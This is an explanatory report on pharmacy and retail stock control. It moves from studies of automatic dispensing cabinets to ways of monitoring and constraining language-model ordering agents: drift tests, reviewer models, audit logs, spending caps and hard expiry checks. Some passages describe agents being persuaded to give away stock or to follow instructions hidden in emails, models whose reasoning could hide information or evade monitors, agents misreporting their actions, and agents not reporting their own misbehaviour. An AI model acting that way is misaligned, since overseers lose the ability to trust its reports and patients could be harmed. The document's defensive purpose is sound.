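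Automatic dispensing cabinets help hospitals oversee controlled drugs, because they log who took what and make missing doses easier to notice. Lichtner, Prgomet and colleagues (2021) studied this in a children's intensive care unit in *Automatic dispensing cabinets and governance of controlled drugs*. Jung and colleagues' summary of that team's work also lists gaps, including that anyone with access to other medicines could take a controlled drug from a shared fridge without a witness, and that staff could steal what is left of a dose.

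### What 54 studies of cabinets found

Jung and colleagues searched six databases in May 2024 and reviewed 54 studies of cabinets in hospitals, 23 of them American and five British. They left out studies mainly about robots. Thirty-two of the reviewed studies dealt with benefits, 15 with problems and seven with both.

The benefits included less nursing time per dose, fewer medication errors and less expired stock. At a British mental health hospital, the time nurses took to give a dose fell from 2.94 minutes to 2.37, which would save about 66 minutes per ward per day, but the fall in errors there was not statistically significant. At a Brazilian hospital, nurses spent less time counting stock, but pharmacy assistants took on several hours a day of refilling and stock control.

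The largest improvements in safety came from changing several things at once. *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates* reports that in a French ward for older patients, errors in giving medicines fell by 53%, wrong doses by 79% and wrong drugs by about 94%. In their discussion, Jung and colleagues attribute the last two reductions to the cabinet. But the hospital also stopped using ordinary ward stock and introduced a robot that packed single doses, so the cabinet may explain only part of those reductions.

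Recurring problems include stockouts, wrong counts and the *override*, a function that lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. Nurses need it in emergencies, but in one emergency department it saved no time for about 27% of overridden drugs, because the pharmacist finished the check before the nurse gave the dose. In a well-known American case, a patient died after a nurse used the override and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, instead of the sedative Versed.

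Fixing one problem can create another. When an American hospital moved more controlled drugs into secure cassettes in its cabinets, the counts became more accurate, but dispensing errors increased. If the hospital had measured only the counts, it would have judged the change a success.

### Automatic ordering at King's College Hospital

*Streamlining and improving controlled drug dispensary workload in a London teaching hospital* (Walsh, Jeffrey and Lai, 2025) reports that the number of orders for controlled drugs rose after King's College Hospital installed cabinets that ordered them automatically. The cabinets were installed on five surgical and trauma wards between March and May 2023. Nurses had previously ordered the drugs by hand in a requisition book.

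At first, staff set the maximum levels using advice from the supplier and nurses. The reorder level was half the maximum. The *critical level*, which triggered orders at weekends, was half the reorder level. In August 2023, two senior technicians reviewed what the pharmacy had issued over the previous three months. They raised the maximum for 24 of the 84 stock lines and lowered it for 40. Orders then fell and stayed below average for at least six months.

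In March 2024, the team replaced this judgement with a formula based on average daily use over 90 days. It rounds each result up to a whole pack and adds half a pack, as the cabinet's software requires. The example here uses invented figures for a ward that gives six ampoules a day from packs of ten:

| Level | Rule | Before rounding | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 7 days' use | 42 | 55 | Sets how far the pharmacy refills |
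| Reorder | 4 days' use | 24 | 35 | Triggers an order on weekdays |
| Critical | 2 days' use | 12 | 25 | Triggers an order at weekends |

The formula didn't significantly change the number of orders. This is weak evidence against it, because the team counted a change as lasting only after six months in a row below average, and the data ended in July 2024, four months after the formula began. Over the whole project, weekend work on these orders fell by 30% from its level before the cabinets. The share of orders that the pharmacy processed in the morning rose from 32% to 54%, and the afternoon share fell from 62% to 48%. The two later figures add up to 102%, so at least one must be slightly wrong, but the shift towards mornings is clear.

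The formula works poorly for drugs that wards use rarely but in large amounts. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a patient who takes 40 mL of methadone twice a day for two days, the only use in three months. This averages 1.78 mL a day over 90 days, which gives a maximum of 150 mL and, without rounding, a reorder level of 7.1 mL. If such a patient arrives when the cabinet is full, three doses leave 30 mL. That is too little for the fourth dose but far above the reorder level, so the cabinet orders nothing.

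The team suggests dividing instead by the number of days on which patients took the drug. This gives 80 mL a day, and five days' use makes the maximum 450 mL. Nobody has tested this version at King's, and it would leave nearly half a litre of methadone on a ward that may not need any for months.

The project team also proposed removing 32 drugs that the pharmacy issued less than once a month. Senior staff rejected eight of the removals because, for instance, some patients with kidney disease needed a lower strength and dying patients needed a particular form of morphine. Usage figures don't include this information, so an agent relying on them alone would have removed all 32.

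Nurses still placed some orders by hand, and pharmacy staff said that many of these duplicated orders the cabinet had already sent. The team didn't count the duplicates or measure how often a ward ran out or a patient missed a dose, although it says the formula keeps enough stock to prevent this. The drop in orders isn't evidence that stock was sufficient. In the Bristol Myers Squibb study, there were occasional stockouts despite lower average costs.

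### Savings that come from a model

European estimates of savings from pharmacy automation come from a model rather than hospital accounts. Orsini, Bellavia and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, revised their 2025 figures after finding that they had used the wrong purchase price for one technology. They now estimate that equipping hospitals across the EU and UK with cabinets would cost €675 million and save €592 million a year.

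About €183 million of the yearly savings comes from less wasted medicine. The model assumes, as stated in its table of inputs, that cabinets eliminate expired and wasted stock completely. The insulin case shows why this assumption is too optimistic. If cabinets prevented only half of the waste, the yearly savings would be about €501 million, so the investment could still make financial sense.

Another €239 million in savings comes from fewer medication errors. The model assumes that errors fall by 53%, as they did on the French ward, which used a robot as well as a cabinet. A hospital that buys only cabinets shouldn't plan on saving that much.

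### From fixed rules to language models

None of these studies tested a language-model agent that controls pharmacy stock. *Clinical and Operational Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Pharmacy* (Simpson and Qasim, 2025) reviews AI in pharmacies more widely, but its main examples are medication reviews, antibiotic prescribing, messages to patients and automated dispensing. Simpson and Qasim also selected cases that reported measurable improvements, so their review is a poor source of evidence about failures. Costco's drug-ordering system is closer to such an agent, though it may not use a language model.

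When an AI agent manages stock, errors can reach patients by the same routes as in pharmacy automation, because those routes start with wrong or missing data. Even a more capable agent can't correct a wrong date if the record is all it has. Staff will probably behave the same way too. If an agent's safety check delays an urgent dose, nurses will need a way to bypass the check, and some will also bypass it when nothing is urgent. Stock levels will still need regular review. At King's, the benefits levelled off after about six months.

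A language model could help with some of the problems at King's. It could compare a nurse's written order with the cabinet's automatic one before the pharmacy fills both, or read a new methadone prescription and order enough for that patient the same day. But ordinary software could also do much of this, and the King's cabinets were already linked to the hospital's prescribing system.

The cabinets' good results don't carry over to language-model agents, because they depend partly on how little a cabinet can do. A cabinet requests only the products on its list, up to a maximum set by a person, and it responds to a given stock count the same way every time. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same record on different days, so a successful test is weaker evidence that the next order will be right. It can also be open to persuasion, unlike a cabinet, which nobody can talk into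 raising its morphine limit. Journalists persuaded Anthropic's vending agents to give away their stock, and someone who wants opioids has a much stronger reason to try.

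## Monitoring a working agent: what to measure and when to raise an alarm

A language-model agent can behave differently from one day to the next, so a shop or pharmacy has to keep checking it while it works, even if it did well in tests.

### Four places to measure

| Where | What to measure | When a fault shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Gaps between record and physical count; missing or impossible expiry dates | At the next count or scan | Whether the agent used the record sensibly |
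| Decisions | Difference from a simple ordering rule; repeat orders; orders for items that don't sell | The same day | Whether an unusual order is wrong |
| Actions | Share of calls that other software rejects; spending per day and per supplier | Within minutes | Bad orders that are valid and affordable |
| Outcomes | Expired units found on the shelf; waste; empty shelves; missing critical medicines | After days, months or years | Which decision was to blame |

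The simple rule can run beside the agent with almost no extra effort, because it uses the same stock figures. It is a fair baseline, since four of the five agents that Shi and colleagues tested on vending machines earned less than such a rule. A large difference between the agent's order and the rule's is a reason to check the order, but the agent may be right. In the trial by Baek and colleagues, the rule counted deliveries that had never arrived, so the model was right to order more.

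Measures of how carefully an agent works can be a poor guide to its financial results. In Zhang and colleagues' supermarket simulation, the reference policy acted again on 99% of products within seven days, compared with 73% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 44% for GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.5 finished with more than twice DeepSeek-V4-Pro's net worth.

Expired units left on the shelf need to be counted separately from waste. Removing yoghurt on its last evening costs the shop money, but an expired medicine left in a drawer is a danger to patients because a nurse could still use it. Staff also find more expired units when they check more stock, so the count should be reported per thousand units checked.

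### Waste and empty shelves together

An agent can cut waste to zero by ordering nothing, so the report on waste should always show availability beside it.

The share of days with any shortage can be a misleading measure of availability, because with 96 products even a well-run store can be short of something on most days. In the supermarket simulation, MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest share of expired goods and was short of at least one product on 52 of its 73 days (71%), while the reference policy had a shortage on 122 of 180 days (68%). Counting *product-days* (one product missing for one day) would distinguish a store that lacks one item from a store that lacks thirty.

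Even product-days can be misleading in a pharmacy, because an average counts every medicine equally. A pharmacy with 98% of its 1,000 medicines in stock is missing 20, and one of them may be the only antidote to a poison. Critical medicines need their own list, with an alert when any of them runs out.

They also tend to produce waste. *Predictors of medicine redistribution at public healthcare facilities in King Cetshwayo District* covers eight facilities in South Africa, where adrenaline injections expired more often than any other medicine in the study. Adrenaline treats severe allergic reactions, so a clinic has to keep it in stock even if no patient ends up needing it. An agent with a target for reducing waste would probably start by cutting the adrenaline stock.

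A real improvement reduces both expired stock and stockouts. *Impact of an enterprise controlled substance management system* reports on two American hospitals that changed how they managed controlled drugs. At one, the number of times staff removed expired drugs fell from 142 to about 32 a month, while stockouts fell from 0.9% to 0.26%. At the other, removals fell from 102 to 10 a month and stockouts from 0.7% to 0.12%. The period before the change was only 30 days, and the period after it came more than a year later, so other changes may have helped.

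Hospitals also need to measure availability both in ward cabinets and across the whole site. When a cabinet runs out of a drug, staff may only have to fetch more from the pharmacy, but if the whole site has run out, a patient may miss a dose. *Impact of connected dispensing technology with advanced analytics* covers 11 hospital sites. At one of them, stockouts in ward cabinets fell from 1.39% to 1.04%, but the share of stockouts in which the whole site had run out rose from 0.17% to 0.21%. These changes are small and could be due to chance.

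### Why waste figures come too late

Unsold stock with a 90-day life becomes waste about 90 days after it arrives. If an agent starts ordering too much of such a product on 1 March, none of the surplus can expire before 30 May, and by then three months of oversized orders will have arrived. If the agent orders only slightly too much, the first waste appears later, as with the yoghurt, where it took 154 days.

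The delay also makes it easy to blame the wrong model. If the shop switches to a new model on 1 May, most of June's waste comes from the old model's orders, but a manager could conclude that the new model is wasteful and switch back.

### Counting units that will probably expire

An earlier warning comes from comparing each lot with the demand expected before its date. Lots that expire sooner use up some of that demand, so the calculation has to start with the earliest date:

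expected use = the smaller of (units in the lot) and (expected demand before its date − expected use of earlier lots)

units at risk = units in the lot − expected use

Suppose a pharmacy dispenses two packs of a medicine a day and holds three lots:

| Lot | Packs | Days left | Demand before its date | Use of earlier lots | Expected use | At risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
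| B | 80 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 0 |

In total, 60 packs are at risk. A program that checked each lot separately would find only the 40 in lot A, because it would compare lot B's 80 packs with the full demand of 120 packs, half of which lot A will meet.

The zero for lot C is slightly too low, because demand over 30 days won't be exactly 60. If demand follows a Poisson distribution, about three packs of lot C will expire on average.

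The pharmacy must also count the days to the last safe dispensing date, because of the last-dose rule. If each pack holds 30 daily tablets, patients could safely start on lot A only today or tomorrow. Nearly all of lot A is therefore already at risk, which roughly doubles the total at risk to almost 120 packs.

The demand figure should come from recorded sales, not from the agent's forecast. If the agent ordered too much because it wrongly expected sales of four packs a day, using that forecast in the same calculation would show no packs at risk in any lot and hide the surplus.

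Health officials have used this measure on a large scale. *COVID-19 Vaccine Collaborative Supply Planning* describes a tool that combined vaccine stocks, usage and expiry dates to estimate how many doses would expire and when. This gave countries time to use the doses in campaigns or send them elsewhere. The tool assumed that clinics would use the earliest-expiring doses first. In a shop, customers reach to the back of the shelf for fresher items, so more stock will expire than this method estimates.

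The same table gives an early warning of shortages. The pharmacy's 240 packs would last 120 days if none expired, but the last lot expires on day 90. If a new delivery takes 100 days, the pharmacy should order now despite its surplus.

### Checking a sample of shelves

All these calculations rely on the recorded dates, so someone has to compare some of them with the packs. If a share *p* of bins has a wrong date and staff check *n* bins at random, then

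chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose 2% of bins are wrong. Each check has a 98% chance of finding a correct date, and the chance that 149 checks in a row all do so is 0.98^149, or 4.9%. The staff therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong date. Rarer errors take many more checks:

| Share of bins with a wrong date | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
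| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed to be fairly sure of finding an error is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. This *rule of three* also works backwards. If 149 checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ 149, or about 2%. A hospital with 2,000 bins could therefore still have up to 40 wrong dates.

The checks must be random. The formula doesn't apply if staff choose bins that are easy to reach or check a whole cabinet that one careful technician loaded. Checking records that a program predicts are wrong will find more errors per check, but those results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. A pharmacy could do both, with five random checks a day and a few more on records the program flags.

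Random checks are also poor at finding a single dangerous error. If one of 2,000 bins holds expired insulin, 149 random checks have only a 7% chance of including it. For products like insulin, a hard check when staff enter the expiry date is far better.

### Detecting a slow drift in orders

An agent's orders can creep upwards without any single order looking strange. An ordinary *control chart* tends to miss this because it flags only values more than three standard deviations from the mean. A *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

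Raw order sizes are a poor choice for the test because they rise and fall with demand. It is better to divide the agent's weekly orders by what the simple rule would have ordered. Suppose this ratio normally averages 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each week, software calculates

*z* = (ratio − 1.00) ÷ 0.10

*S* = last week's *S* + *z* − *k*, or zero if that is negative

and raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from adding up. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, recommends setting *k* to half the shift that the test should detect. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5. A common choice for *h* is 5.

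| Week | Ratio | *z* | *z* − 0.5 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes in week 7, although no week comes near the ordinary chart's limit of 1.30. According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, a test with these settings takes about 10 periods on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and gives a false alarm about once in 465 periods. The ordinary chart would take about 44 periods to detect the same shift, because only 2.3% of periods would pass its limit.

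If each test raises one false alarm in 465 days, a shop that ran a separate daily test for each of 10,000 products would get about 21 false alarms a day. With one test for each of 40 product categories, it would get a false alarm roughly every 12 days. These figures assume that each day's orders are independent of the previous day's, which isn't quite true, since a large order today usually means a smaller one tomorrow. Using weekly totals reduces this problem.

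After a change of model, the shop can start *S* at half the limit instead of zero. In SigmaXL's figures, this cuts the average detection time from about 10 periods to 6 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

A monitor may also need recalibrating when the agent's model changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied a cumulative-sum test to signals such as an agent's choice of tools, response times and errors. When the monitor was calibrated on one small model and used on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and could barely distinguish good runs from bad. It worked well again after it was recalibrated on the second model. A test on order sizes may transfer better than one on signals like these, but a shop should expect a few weeks of uncertain alarms after each change of model.

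### A hundred alerts for four faults

Suppose software checks 10,000 items every day and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Five items have real faults, and the software catches four. Of the other 9,995 items, about 100 set off false alarms. Staff get about 104 alerts, of which 4 are real.

Checking 104 alerts at three minutes each takes more than five hours a day, and 96% of them are false alarms. Staff will soon stop reading them closely. A stricter setting that reduced the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 13 alerts, even if it missed one more fault. The shorter list, with three real faults instead of four, may well protect patients better because someone will read all of it.

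Hospitals have long had this problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one hospital's software produced 7,098 alerts from 92,272 orders, and doctors overrode 92% of the alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems. Many of the alerts were pointless, so an override isn't necessarily a mistake. But doctors who dismiss most alerts can easily dismiss an important one too. A study cited in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* found that clinicians' acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert.

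Fewer alerts can help. The review of shared decision support also describes a medical centre whose software gave an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. If the redesign kept every useful alert, the useful share rose from about one in twelve to about one in three.

Some alerts are badly designed from the start. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that warns doctors a patient's medication list is unverified if they open it before the pharmacist has finished with it. A stock system could similarly report missing expiry dates while staff are still unpacking the delivery. Managers should check every month which alerts staff always dismiss, then fix or remove them.

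The remaining alerts need ranking. For ordinary goods, the software can multiply the chance that an alert is real by the likely loss. Forty tubs of yoghurt worth 60 in total, with a 90% chance of expiring, score 54. An order worth 2,000, with a 5% chance of being a duplicate, scores 100, so that alert ranks higher even though it is probably false.

A pharmacy shouldn't rank alerts about harm to patients by the money at stake. It can put alerts about possibly expired medicine and missing critical medicines first, then discrepancies in controlled drugs, and rank only the rest by money. Each alert also needs a named person who will act on it.

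Grouping alerts that share a cause shortens the list further. If a supplier's file arrives without expiry dates, it may trigger 60 alerts, one per product, but staff need only one alert with the 60 products listed underneath. The group should take the rank of its most serious item. Otherwise, a missing date on a vial of insulin could sit at the bottom of the list under "delivery file incomplete".

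### Reading the agent's reasons

A language-model agent can explain its orders, and many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning can reveal intentions that an order doesn't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, notes that when models cheat, manipulate data or follow instructions hidden in a document, their reasoning often reveals it. If a supplier's email tricks an agent, the reasoning might show this before the order goes out.

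Researchers disagree about how far to trust these explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every main model tested, the model's explanations helped others predict what it would do in similar cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that explanations are unlikely to come from real self-examination, and that a single run is weak evidence because even removing a comma from the input can change the output.

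*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways written reasoning can mislead. The model may settle on an answer first and then make up a justification. It may need to write the text to compute its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. The first is the most obvious worry for a shop, because an invented reason for an order looks just like a real one.

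Reasoning has also become harder to monitor in some of the newest models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, substantially harder to monitor, and that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors, though the evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. A stock agent has less reason to hide anything, but a shop that relies on reading its reasoning should check after each upgrade that this still works. Many shops also see only a summary of the reasoning, because developers often keep the full text private.

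An agent that explains itself honestly can still order badly. In Deb and Krishnan's importer simulation, agents identified the problem correctly but placed bad orders.

The numbers in an agent's explanation are often its most useful parts, because ordinary software can check them. If an agent writes that 104 units are on the way, software can compare that figure with the supplier's records. Dubey tested this kind of check by recalculating each agent's stated total from the data its tools had returned. The check caught 60% of failures, or 96% when the software also checked that the agent had made every required call. It raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs or in 64 later ones, though by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%.

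Asking the agent to report its own mistakes works poorly. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a way to report their own misbehaviour as it happened. None reported a serious case, even when pressed harder to use the reporting tools.

### A second model as reviewer

A second language model can read every order, which no buyer has time to do. Its accuracy depends heavily on the information it is given.

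*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested LLM judges on runs by agents that work in simulated patient records. Ghafouri inserted one error into each copy of a correct run, which produced 416 faulty runs. Six models then reviewed the correct and faulty runs separately. Each model's score is the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of correct runs it flagged, so a model that flags everything scores zero.

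Reviewers that saw only the final answer scored about zero and flagged 56% of the correct runs. Reviewers given the agent's actions, the data it received and its reasoning averaged 0.75. Most of the benefit came from the actions and data. Adding the reasoning didn't improve the overall score, and it made reviewers worse at noticing when an agent misreported a value, perhaps because a plausible explanation persuaded them. A shop should therefore give its reviewer the stock record and the order, and keep the agent's reasoning for people who investigate a problem.

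Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that a detection rate alone can mislead. A model that reviewed only the customer's request and the final reply seemed to catch 34% to 76% of certain faults that didn't change the reply. It couldn't have seen these faults and was flagging many runs, good and bad. When told to check each step, the same model caught every such fault and flagged none of 100 correct runs, though this was in a simple simulated support desk.

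Fixed rules and model reviewers miss different things. The stock examples below are the nearest equivalents of Ghafouri's medical errors, which she didn't test in a shop or pharmacy:

| Error in Ghafouri's test | Equivalent for a stock agent | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by most of the six reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required check | Orders without reading the stock record | 100% | 95% |
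| Claimed an action it hadn't taken | Reports an order it never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong unit | Orders cases instead of single packs | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code | Orders the wrong strength | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported a value | Quotes a stock level that the record doesn't show | 70% | 35% |

Together, the rules and the majority of reviewers caught 97% of all errors. Better rules could probably close some of the gaps, for example by comparing the product code with the request.

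Some of the reviewers' misses are worrying. In nine of 40 cases examined informally, reviewers noted in their explanations that a reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, which the other reviewers all caught.

Reviewers also add false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs had faults, only 25% of the best reviewer's warnings would be real. Faults may be much rarer in stock orders. One of her two best reviewers caught 85% of faults and flagged 3% of correct runs. At those rates, if 5 orders in 10,000 were bad, the reviewer would raise about 300 false alarms and four real ones. A reviewer is better suited to checking a few hundred large or unusual orders than every routine one.

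*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) provides the closest evidence from shops. It studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 generated conversations, people found 23 separate defects, while the automated quality gate flagged nothing. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the reviewing model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But its form had only three headings, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about carts and confirmations under "brand voice", and the gate didn't read the form. A shop can guard against this by planting a fake fault in a test order and checking whether the warning reaches a person.

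That reviewer was also weakest on problems that spanned several messages, such as when a customer mentions a dairy allergy after adding a milky coffee. Repeat stock orders pose the same difficulty, because each order looks sensible until someone sees the previous five. The reviewer therefore needs the recent order history as well as today's order.

Reviewers can also miss failures caused by corrupted data. Dubey's reviewer, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures overall with 5% false alarms. It caught every agent that drifted from its goal but only 18% of cases where the agent had received bad data. A reviewer that reads the same wrong stock record as the agent will usually approve the resulting order.

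Adding more reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because models tend to make some of the same mistakes. Ghafouri's six reviewers together scored 0.85, against 0.81 for the best one alone. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten reviewing models, and a higher correlation among the most accurate ones. If two reviewers each miss 15% of bad orders and their errors are independent, 2.3% of bad orders get past both. With a correlation of 0.21, 4.9% do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, so a shop should at least choose a reviewer from a different company.

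Model reviewers are better at judging an agent's average performance than at catching individual bad orders. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best reviewer of agents that operate phones had a balanced accuracy of 90.9%, and its estimates of success rates closely followed human ones across 24 agents. A reviewer like this is useful for comparing two versions of an agent, even if it misses some bad orders.

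According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), people can't assume that a reviewer who is accurate on one agent will be as accurate on another, because accuracy depends on the runs being reviewed. The paper recommends auditing a random sample in which each run has a known chance of being picked. For example, suppose a reviewer passes 10,000 orders and flags 300, of which 30 are actually bad. A buyer checks a random 200 of the passed orders, or one in 50, and finds two bad ones. That suggests the reviewer passed about 100 bad orders and caught only 30 of about 130. The estimate is rough, since two bad orders in a sample of 200 are consistent with anything from about 12 to 360 among those passed, but without the sample the shop would have no estimate of how many the reviewer missed.

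### What the log must hold

Suppose the yoghurt agent should order 36 tubs, but 432 arrive. The stock record may have been wrong, the model may have miscalculated, or the dairy may have made a mistake. Each error needs a different fix, but a log entry that reads "yoghurt order placed" doesn't show which one occurred. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes such an action as covered but not recoverable, because the log omits what the agent sent and the response it received.

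This entry would solve the case:

| What to store | Yoghurt example |
|---|---|
| Decision number, time, shop and product | Order 5521, 06:02, plain yoghurt |
| Model version, settings and instructions | The exact versions in use that morning |
| Everything the model read, including its own notes | 84 tubs in stock, last count three weeks ago, none on order, demand of 40 a day |
| What the simple rule would have ordered | 36 tubs |
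| The agent's stated reason | Needs 36 more tubs to cover three days |
| The exact call to the ordering system and its reply | Quantity 36, unit "case"; accepted |
| Hard checks and their results | Spending limit passed |
| Who approved it, when, and what they saw | Nobody; the order was below the approval limit |
| What happened afterwards | 432 tubs delivered, with lot number, expiry date, and units sold and thrown away |

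The agent entered 36 in a field that counts cases of twelve. Its reason and arithmetic were correct, so the mistake is visible only in the exact tool call.

Several recent proposals recommend logging much the same fields. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the model's version, its exact input and the rule that turned its output into an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the authority under which the agent acted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes plans the agent rejected, and calls for companies to protect logs against tampering.

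*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the point that the log should store what the model read, not just which files were available. The attendance policy that Luna failed to recall was in its stored notes, so a list of available files would have suggested that Luna had read the policy even though a log of its input would have shown otherwise.

Separate software should record each call as it passes through. The same paper compares an independent record like this with the agent's own account. That comparison would quickly expose an order that an agent claimed to have placed but hadn't. The agent shouldn't be able to edit either record.

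A shop or pharmacy needs to log the agent's decisions as they happen, because running the model again later may give a different answer to the same input. It also needs to keep the log entries for as long as the stock's shelf life. If a pharmacy deletes its entries after a year, it won't be able to explain why a medicine with a three-year shelf life is expiring in large numbers.

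## Limits on action, human approval and manual fallback

Monitoring finds most bad orders only after the agent has placed them. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish such oversight from control, which works before or during an action, and warn that people often confuse the two. A shop that only monitors its agent can work out why it received 432 tubs of yoghurt instead of 36, but it will already have the excess stock.

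### Sorting actions by harm

How freely an agent should act depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether staff could undo it in time. A reasonable starting point is:

| Action | Worst likely mistake | Can staff undo it? | What to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a pack | A usable product is unavailable for a few hours | Yes | Alone, with an alert if it is the last pack of a critical medicine |
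| Cut a price | Stock sells below cost | The price, but not the sales | Alone, up to a cap |
| Order before the supplier's cut-off time | A surplus or a shortage | Yes, until the cut-off | Alone, up to a cap |
| Order or cancel after the cut-off | The same, often with extra fees | Only if the supplier agrees | With approval |
| Move stock to another branch | The first branch runs out | Usually, with a second trip | Up to a cap for food, with approval for medicines |
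| Use a new supplier | Fake or unsafe goods | Not once customers have them | With approval |
| Change a medicine's count or expiry date | A theft stays hidden, or expired stock looks usable | Only if someone notices | Barred |
| Destroy medicine | Usable stock is lost during a shortage | No | Barred; the agent can only suggest it |
| Release a dose | A patient is harmed | No | Barred |

An agent can manage stock without releasing doses, so barring it from releasing them has little downside. But it does need to make many price cuts and orders, and larger mistakes do more damage. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions automated pricing that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), reports that Zalando, a large European online fashion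 retailer, guards against such mistakes by capping discounts and week-to-week price changes.

It is easy to set a cap on orders too high. If the shop had let the agent order anything it could sell before the expiry date, the order for 432 tubs of yoghurt would have passed. Together with the 84 tubs already in stock, that makes 516, which the shop would sell in 13 days, and the yoghurt lasts 14. A cap of three times what the simple rule would order, or 108 tubs, would have stopped the order, provided the software converted cases to tubs before comparing the numbers.

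The cap also has to cover daily totals. If it applies only to single orders, an agent with a $2,000 limit can spend $2,100 in three orders of $700, even without trying to get around the rule. Critical medicines also need a minimum, because a cap doesn't prevent an agent from ordering nothing.

A shop can easily review orders before a supplier's cut-off time. If the dairy accepts changes until 10:00 and the agent finishes its order at 06:02, ordinary software can hold the order until 09:45 and then send it unless the manager has changed it. The manager has nearly four hours to review the order, which still arrives on time if she doesn't.

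Any action that waits for approval needs a default for when nobody answers. The default should be to do nothing for a first order from a new supplier, but to place a capped order with the usual supplier for a critical medicine, because running out can harm patients. The agent may also behave erratically while it waits. When staff at Andon Labs took more than half an hour to deal with some refunds, one of their agents wrote at length about a "nuclear payment" crisis and created many pointless notes and tasks.

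### How a hard check works

Take the pack of medicine from the barcode example, lot K4471, which expires on 28 February 2027. On 10 January, a pharmacy is about to supply it to a patient who will take one tablet a day for 60 days, starting that day. The check runs in five steps:

1. The scanner reads the product number, lot number and expiry date from the pack.
2. The pharmacy's software compares the product and strength with the prescription.
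3. It looks up the lot in the lists of recalls and extended expiry dates, and looks for an earlier beyond-use date.
4. It calculates the day of the last dose, which is 10 March.
5. Since 10 March is after 28 February, it refuses the pack and asks for another.

A 30-day supply would end on 8 February, so the same pack would pass. The agent has no part in this check and no permission to edit the rule or the lists. The software refuses a pack that fails, even if the agent put it at the top of its list of stock to use up. A line in the agent's instructions such as "never supply expired medicine" isn't a hard check, because the agent can fail to follow it or someone can persuade it to make an exception.

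If the software can't read the date on a pack, it should refuse the pack until a pharmacist has read the date. Otherwise a pack with a smudged barcode could be accepted without a date check.

A supermarket can't set its tills to reject every product without a date in the barcode, because they would reject nearly everything it sells. It can print its own dated barcodes for the riskiest products, such as fresh chicken, and rely on shelf checks for the rest.

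The check also fails when the stored date is wrong. It would have passed the North Carolina hospital's expired insulin at the drawer every day for six months. Scanning the vial at the bedside wouldn't have caught the error either, because a barcode can't hold a beyond-use date. Software has to catch such errors when staff load the cabinet.

Staff can also accidentally defeat a check by scanning one box several times instead of scanning each box once. If the boxes have serial numbers, the software can reject duplicates.

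### When people overrule the software

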